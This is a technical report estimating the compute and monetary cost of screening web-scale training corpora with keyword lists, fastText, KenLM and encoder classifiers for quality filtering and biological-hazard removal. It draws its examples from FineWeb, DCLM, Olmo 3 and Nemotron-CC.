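# The compute cost of screening web-scale training corpora with classifiers

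## What is counted when a training corpus is screened?

A large language model learns from text, most of it web pages, that its developers select before training. They make part of this selection with classifiers, programs that read a document and return a label or a score. Developers run classifiers over trillions of tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model splits text), usually to keep the more instructive pages and sometimes to remove knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. A pass is one run of a classifier over every document in a corpus. It uses computing power that could have gone into training, and how much it uses relative to training depends mostly on the size of the classifier and the amount of text it reads.

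### From web crawl to training set

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been growing since 2007. Developers first extract the readable text from each page's HTML, discarding menus and boilerplate. They then apply rules that take little compute to drop pages that come from blocked addresses, are in the wrong language, are very short or are full of repetition. Next, they remove duplicates, which are very common on the web. A classifier scores the remaining pages, and a threshold on the score determines which ones are kept. *FLUX* (2026), a recent pipeline for Common Crawl, describes existing pipelines as largely the same in their core design but different in how each step works.

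*Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) gives one of the fuller recent accounts of this route. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents. Rules cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or about 8.1 trillion tokens. The institute then ran two classifiers, one for topic and one for quality, on all the remaining web documents. The final training mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 4.5 trillion came from web pages. If the two classifiers had run before duplicates were removed, they would have processed four times as many documents (own calculation: 38.8 billion / 9.7 billion). A small classifier that identifies a page's language did run earlier, so even within one pipeline, different classifiers process very different amounts of text.

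Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report the same funnel in tokens in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They had 36 trillion tokens after the basic rules, 20 trillion after removing duplicates within each snapshot, and 15 trillion after further rules. Their classifier scored every page in those 15 trillion tokens for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens.

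Changing a classifier's threshold changes what a developer removes, but not the compute needed to run the classifier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) screened a corpus for biological-weapons-related knowledge and tried two thresholds on one classifier. The stricter threshold removed 4.96% of the documents meant for the last phase of training, and the looser one removed 2.02%.

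That project is an example of hazard screening, which uses the same machinery as quality filtering for a different purpose. A quality filter ranks documents and favours those at the top, and a good page discarded by mistake can be replaced by another. A hazard screen looks for a rare kind of document, and missing one matters more than discarding a harmless page, so O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. Because hazardous documents are rare, the team could also check every document against a blocklist of suspicious terms and send only those with at least two hits to a neural classifier. More than nine in ten documents never reached the classifier. Nobody has a comparable word list for good writing, so a quality classifier generally has to process every document.

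*Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier open corpus, warns that "quality filter" poorly describes the result of filtering and that "toxicity" has no single definition. A hazard screen also needs a definition of hazardous text. *Deep Ignorance* defines it by resemblance to a set of papers behind a public test of biological knowledge, and treats those papers as a stand-in for truly dangerous text.

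### Classifiers in order of cost

A blocklist takes the least compute of any screen, since it needs only text lookups on an ordinary processor (CPU). FastText takes the next least. It is a linear classifier that adds up learned vectors for the words and word pairs in a document, and it also runs on CPUs. The Allen Institute used fastText for both of its passes over the web pool. It already had neural networks that sorted pages by topic, but it trained a fastText model to approximate their output because that model ran faster.

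An encoder classifier is a small neural network of the BERT type, usually with 0.1 to 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), plus a scoring layer on top. It takes word order and context into account, and at web scale it needs graphics processors (GPUs). Small language models are larger, with a few billion parameters, and a developer can ask them questions about a document. The Allen Institute used Google's Gemma 3 this way to find personal information in academic PDFs. It gave the 12-billion-parameter version only the first page of each document and the 4-billion version only the first 5,000 characters, so a pass over every document need not process every token.

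Large language models, with 70 billion parameters or more, can also be used to judge text, but developers rarely run models of that size over a whole corpus. Instead, they use them to label a sample. Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to score 460,000 pages. They trained a scoring layer on an existing encoder with 410,000 of those scores, kept the rest for validation, and used the encoder to score the remaining trillions of tokens.

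*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) gives rough numbers for such an ordering. If a language model reading a document once takes 1 unit of compute, word-based methods take about 0, a BERT-sized network takes a small fraction, and methods that also compute gradients take about 3. The paper covers fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training, but the same arithmetic applies to screening a pretraining corpus. Using more compute does not always give a better filter. In the quality-filtering experiments in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a simple word-pair classifier beat the methods that used more compute.

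### Units that can disagree

The steadiest measure of a pass is the amount of arithmetic in it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. A given network reading a given text needs about the same number of FLOP on any machine. Developers, though, pay for machines, so they often report GPU-hours: one GPU occupied for one hour, whether or not it is kept busy. Utilisation connects the two. It is the FLOP a processor performs per second, divided by the most it could perform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the conversion:

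FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, an Nvidia GPU that appears in many published figures. Real jobs fall well short of the peak. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives 120 trillion FLOP per second as the rate a healthy training set-up should reach on the older A100. This is a utilisation of 40%, based on the Commission's assumed peak of 300 trillion for that chip (own calculation).

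Utilisation varies enough between jobs to change a comparison. Li and colleagues list both units for the same training runs. Their smallest model, with 412 million parameters, takes 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 26 H100-hours, while a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP and 3,700 H100-hours. The second job is 285 times as big as the first in FLOP but only 142 times as big in GPU-hours, because utilisation was about 22% for the small model and 43% for the large one (own calculation, from the peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second). Classifiers are small networks, and if they also have lower utilisation than large models, screening will look larger relative to training in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

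Engineers measure throughput most directly, as the number of tokens or documents that one processor classifies per second. Dividing the corpus size by the throughput gives the processor time. Converting documents per second to tokens per second requires the average document length, which was about 840 tokens in the Allen Institute's web pool (own calculation: 8.14 trillion tokens / 9.67 billion documents). The classifier and the model may also split the same text differently, which changes the token count.

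The last unit is money. The cost of screening varies with the rental price of a GPU, which depends on the supplier, the contract and the year. But money is the only unit that covers all of the work. Blocklists and fastText run on CPUs, so a count of GPU-hours excludes them. O'Brien and colleagues also leave CPU work out of their FLOP total because they judge that it takes far less compute than the GPU work.

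The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of its numerical precision, but GPUs generally perform low-precision arithmetic faster. A classifier run at low precision can therefore finish in fewer hours with the same FLOP count.

### Where the 2 and the 6 come from

Two rules of thumb turn the size of a network into FLOP. A network keeps nearly all its parameters in matrices and processes a token by multiplying a vector, which represents the token, by one matrix after another. In such a multiplication each parameter meets one number from the vector. The processor multiplies the two and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out this count, and the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used it in the same year. Running text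 through the network in this way is a forward pass, and a classifier does nothing else:

cost of reading ≈ 2 × classifier parameters × tokens read

The scoring layer accounts for very little of a classifier's compute. It reduces a vector to a single number once per document, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts this at 2 FLOP per vector entry. That is about 2,000 FLOP for a vector of 1,024 entries, while a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier uses 800 million FLOP per token.

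Training needs a forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the model's prediction better. For every matrix the backward pass involves two further multiplications, each as large as the forward one. One of them gives the adjustment for the matrix's own parameters. The other carries the error signal back to the preceding layer, which cannot compute its own adjustments without it. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives this from the chain rule of calculus. The backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and with the forward pass the sum is 6:

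cost of training ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens trained on

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. The unused parameters add no compute for that token, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) states the rule in terms of active parameters. A token counts once for every time the model trains on it.

Both rules are approximations, and some of the compute they leave out is a larger share of the total for a small classifier than for a large model. Attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, adds more compute as documents get longer. How To Scale Your Model estimates this addition, as a fraction of the compute the rules count, as the length of the text in tokens divided by eight times the width of the network. For a network 1,024 wide, attention adds 6% for a text of 512 tokens and doubles the compute for one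 of 8,192 tokens (own calculation, for a network in which every token attends to every other).

A model's parameter count depends on whether it includes the embedding table, which converts tokens to vectors by lookup and involves almost no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues leave the table out, but others include it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, a network with 12 layers, a width of 768 and their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has 85 million parameters in its layers and 39 million in the table. Counting the table would overstate the compute used by a classifier of that shape by 45% (own calculation). In a model with many billions of parameters, the table is a small share of the total.

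On the training side the usual deviation is upward. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. EleutherAI bounds the extra work at one more forward pass, which would turn the 6 into an 8. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 on their own runs, and they name this recomputation as the main cause. (Their appendix also gives the backward pass as 2 FLOP per parameter per token. This must be a slip, since it contradicts the total of 6 in the sentence before.)

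### The screening share

The screening share is the compute spent on screening divided by the compute spent on training the model. Yin and Rush likewise put selection and training into one budget, though they ask which split gives the best-performing model, and a hazard screen has another purpose. With the two rules, the share for one full pass is

share = (2 × classifier parameters × tokens read) / (6 × active parameters × tokens trained on)

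A classifier with 0.4 billion parameters uses 2 × 0.4 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to read one trillion tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on the same tokens once uses 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Screening therefore uses about 1.9% as much compute as training (own calculation). This percentage doesn't depend on the number of tokens, because both process the same tokens, but it falls as the trained model gets larger.

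The token counts cancel only when the classifier and the model read the same number of tokens. When they don't, the cost must be multiplied by the screened-to-trained ratio, which is the number of tokens the classifier reads divided by the number the model trains on. In the Allen Institute's pipeline this ratio was about 1.4 (8.14 trillion / 5.93 trillion), which would raise the classifier's compute from 1.9% to 2.6% of training compute. A model that trained once on the educational subset of FineWeb would have a ratio of 11.5 (15 trillion / 1.3 trillion), and the same classifier would then use 22% as much compute as training. The ratios and resulting percentages are this report's own calculations. The 22% figure is fair for a severe quality filter. A hazard screen that removes a few per cent of a corpus has a ratio close to 1, unless the model trains on only part of the screened text or goes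 through it several times.

The denominator also needs to be stated, because using the 8.32 that O'Brien and colleagues measured instead of 6 lowers the example's 1.9% to 1.4% (own calculation). When developers report training compute, the European Commission lets them choose whether to count recomputation and asks them to include the generation of non-public synthetic data. Its lists do not mention data filtering.

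So far the formula covers only compute that grows in proportion to the corpus. Building a classifier also takes a fixed amount of compute, because a labeller has to score a sample and the classifier has to learn from it. Penedo and colleagues labelled 460,000 pages and would have needed no more if FineWeb had been ten times larger. This fixed compute is added to the numerator, and in a small project it can exceed the compute used to run the classifier over the corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, where the models trained on 550 billion tokens, labelling, synthetic examples and classifier training took about 70% of the screening compute (own calculation from the itemised FLOP). A percentage from a project of that size therefore cannot be applied directly to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, where the fixed compute would be spread over about 27 times as much text.

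## How much does a keyword or fastText pass cost?

The only published figure for a full-scale fastText pass comes to about 80,000 CPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens, or roughly $1,400 at a discounted 2024 cloud price (own calculation, inputs below). The classification itself takes very little of that time.

### How fastText scores a document

Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, described fastText as a simple baseline that often matched neural networks. The program first splits a document into words. It looks up each word in a table, where training has stored a vector for it, and does the same for each pair of neighbouring words. There are too many possible pairs to give each its own row, so a hash function assigns every pair to one of 10 million rows, and some pairs share a row. The program then averages all the vectors it has found into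 a single vector for the document. Finally it multiplies this average by a small matrix with one row per class, and turns the results into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(class matrix × average of the vectors)

The amount of arithmetic depends on vector length. A recent classifier described below uses vectors of 256 numbers for single words, word pairs and word triples. For each token, it therefore looks up three rows of the table and performs 3 × 256 = 768 additions. With two classes, the last step takes about 1,000 FLOP per document, or one or two per token. An encoder classifier with 0.1 billion parameters needs 200 million FLOP per token, about 260,000 times as many, and one with 0.4 billion needs about a million times as many (own calculations).

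The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter does not apply to fastText, because each lookup uses only a tiny part of the table. In the largest model that Joulin and colleagues tested, the word-pair table held 2 billion numbers (10 million rows × 200, own calculation), but each pair used only 200 of them.

A GPU would not speed up fastText much. GPUs are fast at multiplying large matrices because they can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. FastText uses each number for one addition and then moves on to another part of the table. Joulin and colleagues used one CPU thread to predict tags for 543,424 photo titles and captions in 97 seconds. The same job took 89 seconds without word pairs, so doubling the lookups added only 9% to the time. A multicore CPU can train fastText on a billion words in under ten minutes.

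### The DataComp-LM classifier

The best-known fastText filter comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), which Li and colleagues built as a test bed for data selection. Participants start from the same web text and use the same training recipe, so that differences between the resulting models come from the data. The full pool has 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents from ten years of Common Crawl.

The team trained the classifier on 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples. OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, supplied 100,000 of the positives. The rest were questions from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, each with its top-rated answer. The negatives were random web pages. The team added word pairs as features but otherwise mostly kept the software's default settings.

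Li and colleagues applied rules to the 240 trillion tokens and removed duplicates before running this classifier. They then kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores, which contained 3.8 trillion tokens. This final set has 3.2 billion documents, so the classifier must have scored about 32 billion. If those documents averaged 836 tokens, as the team found in a sample after removing duplicates, the classifier processed roughly 27 trillion tokens (own calculation).

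To compare the filters, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filter's output. The Core score in the table is the average result on 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy. The FLOP figures are this report's own calculations, based on the size of each model.

| Filter | Model that reads the text | FLOP per token read | Core score |
|---|---|---|---|
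| Rules and duplicate removal only | none | none | 27.5 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | Mistral 7B | 14 billion | 28.6 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the text is) | 154-million-parameter transformer | 0.3 billion | 29.0 |
| Average of the model's top word scores | 154-million-parameter transformer | 0.3 billion | 29.2 |
| fastText | table of words and word pairs | hundreds | 30.2 |

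A linear classifier on top of neural text embeddings scored 27.2, slightly worse than no classifier at all.

A better training set doesn't show that fastText is also the best hazard screen, because a hazard screen has to match people's judgement of what is hazardous. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to judge about 500 documents, and the language model agreed with them better than fastText did, even though its selections made a worse training set. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking, the language model scored about 82% and fastText about 73%. The fastText classifier also seems to respond partly to format. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built to the same recipe and reports that many of the pages with a score of zero were well written and informative. The classifier may have learned to treat news articles, or anything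 not in question-and-answer form, as low quality.

Li and colleagues did not report the CPU-hours or money spent on the classifier stage, but they gave some figures for other parts of the work. Their program for extracting text from web pages processed 4.55 megabytes of raw crawl data per second on one CPU core, compared with 0.56 for a common alternative. They used hundreds of Amazon CPU nodes to download and parse the crawl, but did not say for how long. The training runs for their experiments used an estimated 1.2 million H100-hours. They also dropped the language-model filter and a search for documents with similar meanings because both were too expensive to scale up, but gave no figures for either.

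Other developers have since run the same classifier over their own corpora. *GneissWeb* (2025) pairs it with a second fastText model and cites computational efficiency as a reason. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses it as one of three classifiers that score every document.

### Measured speeds on CPUs

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the compute needed for the classifier stage. They trained a fastText classifier on 600,000 samples and used it to select about 1 trillion English and 120 billion Chinese tokens from larger web corpora. They report that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs, compared with about 6,000 H100 GPU-hours for a neural classifier. These figures are round, so they are probably estimates rather than logged times.

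The processing times in Wang and colleagues' table, 1,000 hours for fastText and 6,000 for the neural classifier, are in different units, so they don't show that fastText is six times as fast. The first is clock time for a whole machine, and the second is the total across all GPUs. Counted per processor, fastText took 80,000 CPU-hours and the neural classifier took 6,000 GPU-hours, so one H100 running the neural classifier processes text about as fast as 13 CPUs running fastText (own calculation). The 6,000 hours fit an encoder trained on a language model's labels, like the one Penedo and colleagues used. Although Wang and colleagues call the classifier "LLM-based", 6,000 hours is too little time for a large model to read every page. Even at its theoretical peak, an H100 would need 8,400 hours to run a 1-billion-parameter model over the same 15 trillion tokens (own calculation: 2 × 1 billion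 × 15 trillion FLOP / 989 trillion FLOP per second).

*Luxical* (Merrick, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from the data-selection company DatologyAI, reports a second comparison, of three scoring pipelines run on 100,000 web documents. DCLM's fastText classifier processed 19.0 mebibytes of text per second, and the FineWeb encoder classifier processed 1.6 on a GPU. The paper does not name the machines used, so this twelvefold gap in speed cannot be converted into cost. The gap in arithmetic is far larger, with the encoder needing hundreds of thousands of times as many FLOP.

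The third pipeline in that test used the company's own tool, Luxical, and processed 23.1 mebibytes per second on a CPU. Luxical counts sequences of five tokens, weights them by rarity and passes the result through a small neural network to produce a vector that summarises the document. A light classifier then scores the vector. The team used each pipeline to cut 600 billion tokens to 60 billion, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each selection. The three models performed about equally well. Scoring the vectors took less than 0.25% of Luxical's running time, so a developer who stores them can try a new classifier with little extra compute.

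Perplexity filters are an older CPU method. KenLM, the usual program, counts how often short sequences of words occur in a reference text and uses the counts to estimate how probable a new document is. Developers discard documents that look improbable. In *Rethinking KenLM*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) timed it on a 128-core cloud machine, which scored 211 million documents in 2,234 seconds for $1.42. Adding a second KenLM model, trained on spam and social media posts to catch bad text that the first one missed, raised the cost to $2.50. To measure quality, they took the pages that the FineWeb classifier rates as educational and checked how many the filter kept. The second model raised this share, averaged over two thresholds, from 81% to 89%. A fastText classifier trained on the same data reached 84%.

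### Where the time goes

At the speed that Wang and colleagues report, each CPU classifies about 52,000 tokens per second and performs 40 million FLOP per second on vectors (own calculation). A modern CPU core can perform billions per second. Memory lookups do not explain the difference, because three lookups per token at a typical 100 nanoseconds each would take less than 2% of the time (own calculation).

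The rest presumably goes to handling text. The program has to read each page from storage, decompress it and split it into words or tokens before classifying it. Wang and colleagues also convert the text to lower case, strip accents and remove extra spaces. More directly, Merrick and colleagues found that splitting text into tokens dominates Luxical's running time. Their neural network uses about 25,000 FLOP per token on an 840-token document (own calculation from the layer sizes), many times what fastText needs, yet their pipeline was faster than fastText's. They wrote their own code for passing tokens between programs because the standard Python interface would have been a major bottleneck.

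Reading the data from storage also limits how fast a pass can run. The DCLM pool is 370 terabytes compressed, so a machine reading one gigabyte per second would need more than four days just to load it (own calculation). Developers split the work across many machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't change the total CPU-hours.

It therefore makes sense to run several light classifiers each time the text is loaded, though the saving varies with the method. In the KenLM test, the second model added 76% to the running time, so running the two together saved only about a quarter of the time of a single-model run (own calculation, assuming both models take equally long).

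### From CPU-hours to money

The KenLM test used 79 CPU-hours and cost $1.42, or $0.018 per CPU-hour (own calculation, from 128 × 2,234 seconds). This was a 2024 spot price, a discounted rate for spare machines that the cloud provider can take back at short notice. The table uses this rate to estimate the cost of screening 15 trillion tokens. For KenLM, it assumes 840 tokens per document, the average in the Allen Institute's web pool. All figures in the table are own calculations.

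| Method | Tokens per second per CPU | CPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens | Cost at $0.018 per CPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (Wang and colleagues) | 52,000 | 80,000 | $1,400 |
| KenLM, one model (Kim and colleagues) | 620,000 | 6,700 | $120 |
| KenLM, two models (Kim and colleagues) | 350,000 | 11,800 | $210 |

The twelvefold difference between fastText and a single KenLM model is probably due more to the set-ups than to the methods. The timings may not cover the same steps, and the machines differ. A developer who can't risk interruptions would pay more than the spot price.

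The fastText pass costs $1,400, which is less than the neural pass as long as an H100-hour costs more than about $0.24. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour, the neural pass costs $12,000, and $1,400 would buy about 700 H100-hours. That is close to the 740 that Li and colleagues list for training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 56 billion tokens. Training their 6.9-billion-parameter model on all 15 trillion tokens would take about 400,000 H100-hours at the speed they report, so at the same price fastText screening would cost a little under 0.2% as much as training. It uses only 0.000002% as many FLOP as training, a figure that badly understates its relative cost (own calculations).

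Testing a filter can take more compute than running it. Wang and colleagues estimate that judging one candidate selection by training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch takes 1,200 H100-hours, more than the pass itself, which is equivalent to 700. They cut the 1,200 to 110 by adding the candidate data to the last stage of training a nearly finished model.

### Searching for a list of terms

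A blocklist search matches text directly, without vectors. The simplest method looks for one term at a time, so it searches each document a thousand times for a list of a thousand terms. The standard alternative is the Aho-Corasick algorithm, published in 1975, which merges all the terms into one tree of characters, where terms with the same beginning share a branch. The program reads the document once, following the tree character by character. When no branch matches the next character, it jumps to the longest other beginning of a term that matches the end of the text it has just read. The running time therefore depends on the length of the document and hardly at all on the length of the list. Counting the hits, as the biology screen in *Deep Ignorance* required, adds almost no time.

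An index lets a team search a corpus for new terms without rereading it. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for both scanning and indexing, and applied them to ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes. To count things such as documents containing personal information, they scanned each corpus on a machine with 224 CPUs. For searches, they used Elasticsearch, which stores a list of the documents that contain each word. Building the index still requires processing the whole corpus once, so an index suits a team that is still revising its blocklist, while a single scan is enough for a finished list.

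I found no published run time for a blocklist scan of a web-scale corpus, but the methods above give a rough guide, because a scan reads the same text and does less computation on it. The largest corpus that Elazar and colleagues studied, the English part of mC4, has 3.9 billion documents and 2.7 trillion tokens in 14.7 terabytes. A pass over it would take about 1,500 CPU-hours and cost $26 at the single-model KenLM speed, or take 14,400 CPU-hours and cost about $260 at the fastText speed. That is between 7 and 64 hours on the 224-CPU machine (my calculations), and a well-written blocklist scan should take about 7 hours or less.

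## How much does a small neural classifier cost over trillions of tokens?

Penedo and colleagues ran a classifier with about 0.1 billion parameters over FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. This is the clearest published figure for running a neural classifier over a web-scale corpus. Wang and colleagues report the same GPU-hours for the same number of tokens, probably for the same job, so the two papers should count as one measurement.

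### The FineWeb-Edu pass

The classifier that picks out FineWeb's educational pages consists of an encoder and a smaller linear scoring layer. The data company Snowflake built the encoder, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, for search. The encoder turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers that summarises the content. Snowflake lists 110 million parameters for a later version, which has the BERT-base architecture. The weights file for *fineweb-edu-classifier* from Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, is 438 megabytes, or about 109 million parameters at 4 bytes each (own calculation). Penedo and colleagues froze the encoder, so only the scoring layer learned from the Llama 3 scores. Producing those scores took separate compute.

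The average speed follows from the two published numbers (own calculation):

15 trillion tokens / 6,000 GPU-hours = 2.5 billion tokens per GPU-hour

2.5 billion tokens / 3,600 seconds ≈ 694,000 tokens per second

Documents in the Allen Institute's web pool averaged 840 tokens, so each H100 scored about 830 documents per second. A hundred H100s would have finished the scoring pass in two and a half days. Training the team's more than 70 test models took an estimated 80,000 H100 GPU-hours, 13 times as many as the scoring pass.

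Merrick and colleagues measured a lower speed for this classifier, 1.6 mebibytes per second. At 5.4 bytes per token, the ratio in the English part of mC4, that is about 310,000 tokens per second, so 15 trillion tokens would take 13,500 GPU-hours (own calculation). The test was small and the GPU is unknown, so the result doesn't contradict the FineWeb figure, but it suggests that another team running the same classifier could easily need twice as many GPU-hours.

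A developer who stores the scores can apply a new threshold without running the classifier again. In addition to its main educational dataset, Hugging Face released a 5.4-trillion-token version with a threshold of 2, which needed no further GPU time for scoring.

### How much of each page the encoder reads

The figure of 694,000 tokens per second counts all the text in the scored documents, but the encoder did not process all of it. In reply to a user's question in *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, Hugging Face said it had truncated long pages to the model's context length, so the classifier scored only their openings. BERT-base accepts at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, and Snowflake's sample code for the encoder truncates text at that length.

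Two token counts follow from this. Tokens covered are all the tokens in the scored documents, and tokens read are those that went through the network. If FineWeb's documents average 840 tokens, the corpus has about 18 billion of them, and at 512 tokens each the encoder read at most 9.1 trillion tokens, or 61% of the text. The true share must be lower, because many pages have fewer than 512 tokens and cannot make up for the long ones. If page lengths followed an exponential distribution, with many short pages and a few very long ones, the encoder would have read about 46%, or 6.8 trillion tokens. (All of these are own calculations, and they ignore the small difference between the token counts of FineWeb and the encoder.)

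Truncation also lowers the screened-to-trained ratio for the educational subset. The earlier figure of 11.5 assumed that the classifier read all 15 trillion tokens, but it read at most 9.1 trillion, so the ratio is no more than 7 (own calculation). About 85 million of the encoder's parameters are in its layers and most of the rest are in the embedding table. Excluding attention, reading every token would therefore take 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the truncated pass took at most 1.6 × 10²¹ (own calculation). The truncated pass used less than a tenth of the FLOP the GPUs could have performed in 6,000 hours.

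The opening of a page is a reasonable sample for a quality filter, because a document that starts out well written usually stays that way. But hazardous material can appear anywhere, such as in the methods section of a long paper with a harmless abstract, and a classifier run on only the first 512 tokens will miss whatever comes after them, however good it is.

Long documents make this much worse. FinePDFs is a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens that Hugging Face extracted from PDF files. Its English part has 1,191 billion tokens in 207 million documents, an average of 5,750 tokens per document. A classifier that reads 512 tokens of each would process at most 9% of the text (own calculation). A developer would also expect PDFs to include many technical reports and scientific papers. In the sample rows for this corpus, documents of up to 3,574 tokens have one educational score each, while one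 of 13,210 tokens has two. Hugging Face therefore evidently scored at least some long documents in more than one piece, but two pieces of 512 tokens would still cover only 8% of that document (own calculation).

One remedy is to split every document into 512-token windows, score each window and keep the highest score. If GPU time grows in proportion to the tokens read, reading all of FineWeb would take at least 9,800 GPU-hours, or about 13,000 if document lengths follow the exponential distribution assumed above (own calculation). GPU time for the English PDFs would increase at least elevenfold. Overlapping the windows by 50 tokens, so that no passage is split, would add about another 11%.

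Scoring more windows also produces more false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, independently of one another. A harmless web page with two windows then has a 2% chance of removal, and a harmless PDF with 12 windows has an 11% chance (own calculation). A developer would have to raise the threshold for long documents or remove only the flagged passages. A compromise that needs less compute is to search the whole document with a blocklist, which could select the windows for the encoder to score.

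### Three classifiers on every document

NVIDIA's 6.3-trillion-token corpus, Nemotron-CC, uses three classifiers because any single one misses good text. In one Common Crawl snapshot, Su and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier and DCLM's fastText classifier agreed on only 10% of the 11.4 million pages that at least one of them rated as high quality.

The team therefore built an ensemble, which combines several classifiers' scores into one. They had two large language models, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B, rate the same 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. They used each set of ratings to train a separate scoring layer on the Snowflake encoder, which they again kept frozen. The third classifier was DCLM's fastText model. All three scored every document.

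The three classifiers' raw scores are on different scales, so the team ranked the documents by each classifier's score and divided each ranking into 20 equal buckets, from 0 (the bottom 5%) to 19 (the top 5%). A document's final score is the highest of its three bucket numbers, so a page in buckets 4, 11 and 17 gets a 17.

Taking the maximum pushes documents upwards. If the three classifiers always agreed, 5% of documents would end up in bucket 19. If they were completely independent of one another, the share would be 14%, because a document would have three separate chances to get there. The published shares are close to the independent case:

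| Quality level | Final buckets | Share of tokens (Su and colleagues) | Share of documents if the classifiers were independent (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 46.2% | 51.3% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 20.4% | 17.3% |
| Low | 0–6 | 9.2% | 4.3% |

The comparison is loose because one column counts tokens and the other counts documents. Still, the three classifiers clearly add different information. In a test on 13 snapshots, the ensemble marked 25% of tokens as high quality, while the individual classifiers marked 9%, 14% and 11%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the ensemble's selection averaged 59.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 58.4 for the best single classifier's selection.

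For a hazard screen, the same rule would remove a document if any of the three classifiers ranked it among the most suspicious. This would catch more hazardous documents than any one classifier alone, but it would also remove every harmless document that any of the three wrongly flagged.

The team used training runs to group the buckets into five levels. For each bucket, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% trained and trained it further on 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that bucket. A full run of 1 trillion tokens took 40 hours on 1,024 H100s, so each test would have taken about 2,000 GPU-hours, and 20 tests about 41,000 (own calculation).

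### What the ensemble pass costs

NVIDIA has not published the cost of the scoring itself. Su and colleagues give no GPU-hours or throughput for it in the paper or its appendices. NVIDIA's walkthrough of the pipeline, *Building Nemotron-CC, A High-Quality Trillion Token Dataset for LLM Pretraining*, gives no classifier speeds either, and the only speed-up it quotes, sixteenfold, is in a passage about removing duplicates. A later NVIDIA recipe, *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, lists only the hardware each step needs: GPUs to classify and CPUs to combine the scores.

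The final corpus has 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text, so the classifiers must have scored at least that much. They probably scored more, because the team applied rule-based filters only after classification, and only to pages outside the high-quality group. In the 13 test snapshots, skipping those filters left 31% more text (own calculation: 1,804 billion / 1,380 billion tokens), which would raise the total to about 5.8 trillion. At FineWeb's speed of 2.5 billion tokens per GPU-hour, two encoder passes over 4.4 to 5.8 trillion tokens take about 3,500 to 4,600 H100 GPU-hours. The fastText pass adds 23,000 to 31,000 CPU-hours at the speed that Wang and colleagues report (own calculations). If these estimates are roughly right, the bucket tests used about ten times as much GPU time as the classifiers.

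In principle, much of the second encoder pass is unnecessary. Both neural classifiers use the same frozen encoder, so they compute the same vector for a given page and differ only in how they turn it into a score. A program could run the encoder once and apply both scoring layers to the result. NVIDIA's sample code instead applies the three classifiers one after another, each to the full dataset. NVIDIA's *Distributed Data Classification*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Curator data-processing library, describes a smaller reduction in computation. Compatible classifiers can share the tokenised text, which avoids tokenising it again, but each network still runs in full.

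The table shows how these choices change the compute needed to screen a corpus the size of FineWeb. I calculated every figure except the 6,000 GPU-hours in the first row, using the speeds from Penedo and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues.

| Screen of 15 trillion tokens | GPU-hours | CPU-hours for fastText |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder classifier, first 512 tokens | 6,000 | none |
| One encoder classifier, every token | 9,800 to 13,000 | none |
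| Two encoder classifiers run separately, plus fastText | 12,000 | 80,000 |
| Two scoring layers on one shared encoder, plus fastText | about 6,000 | 80,000 |

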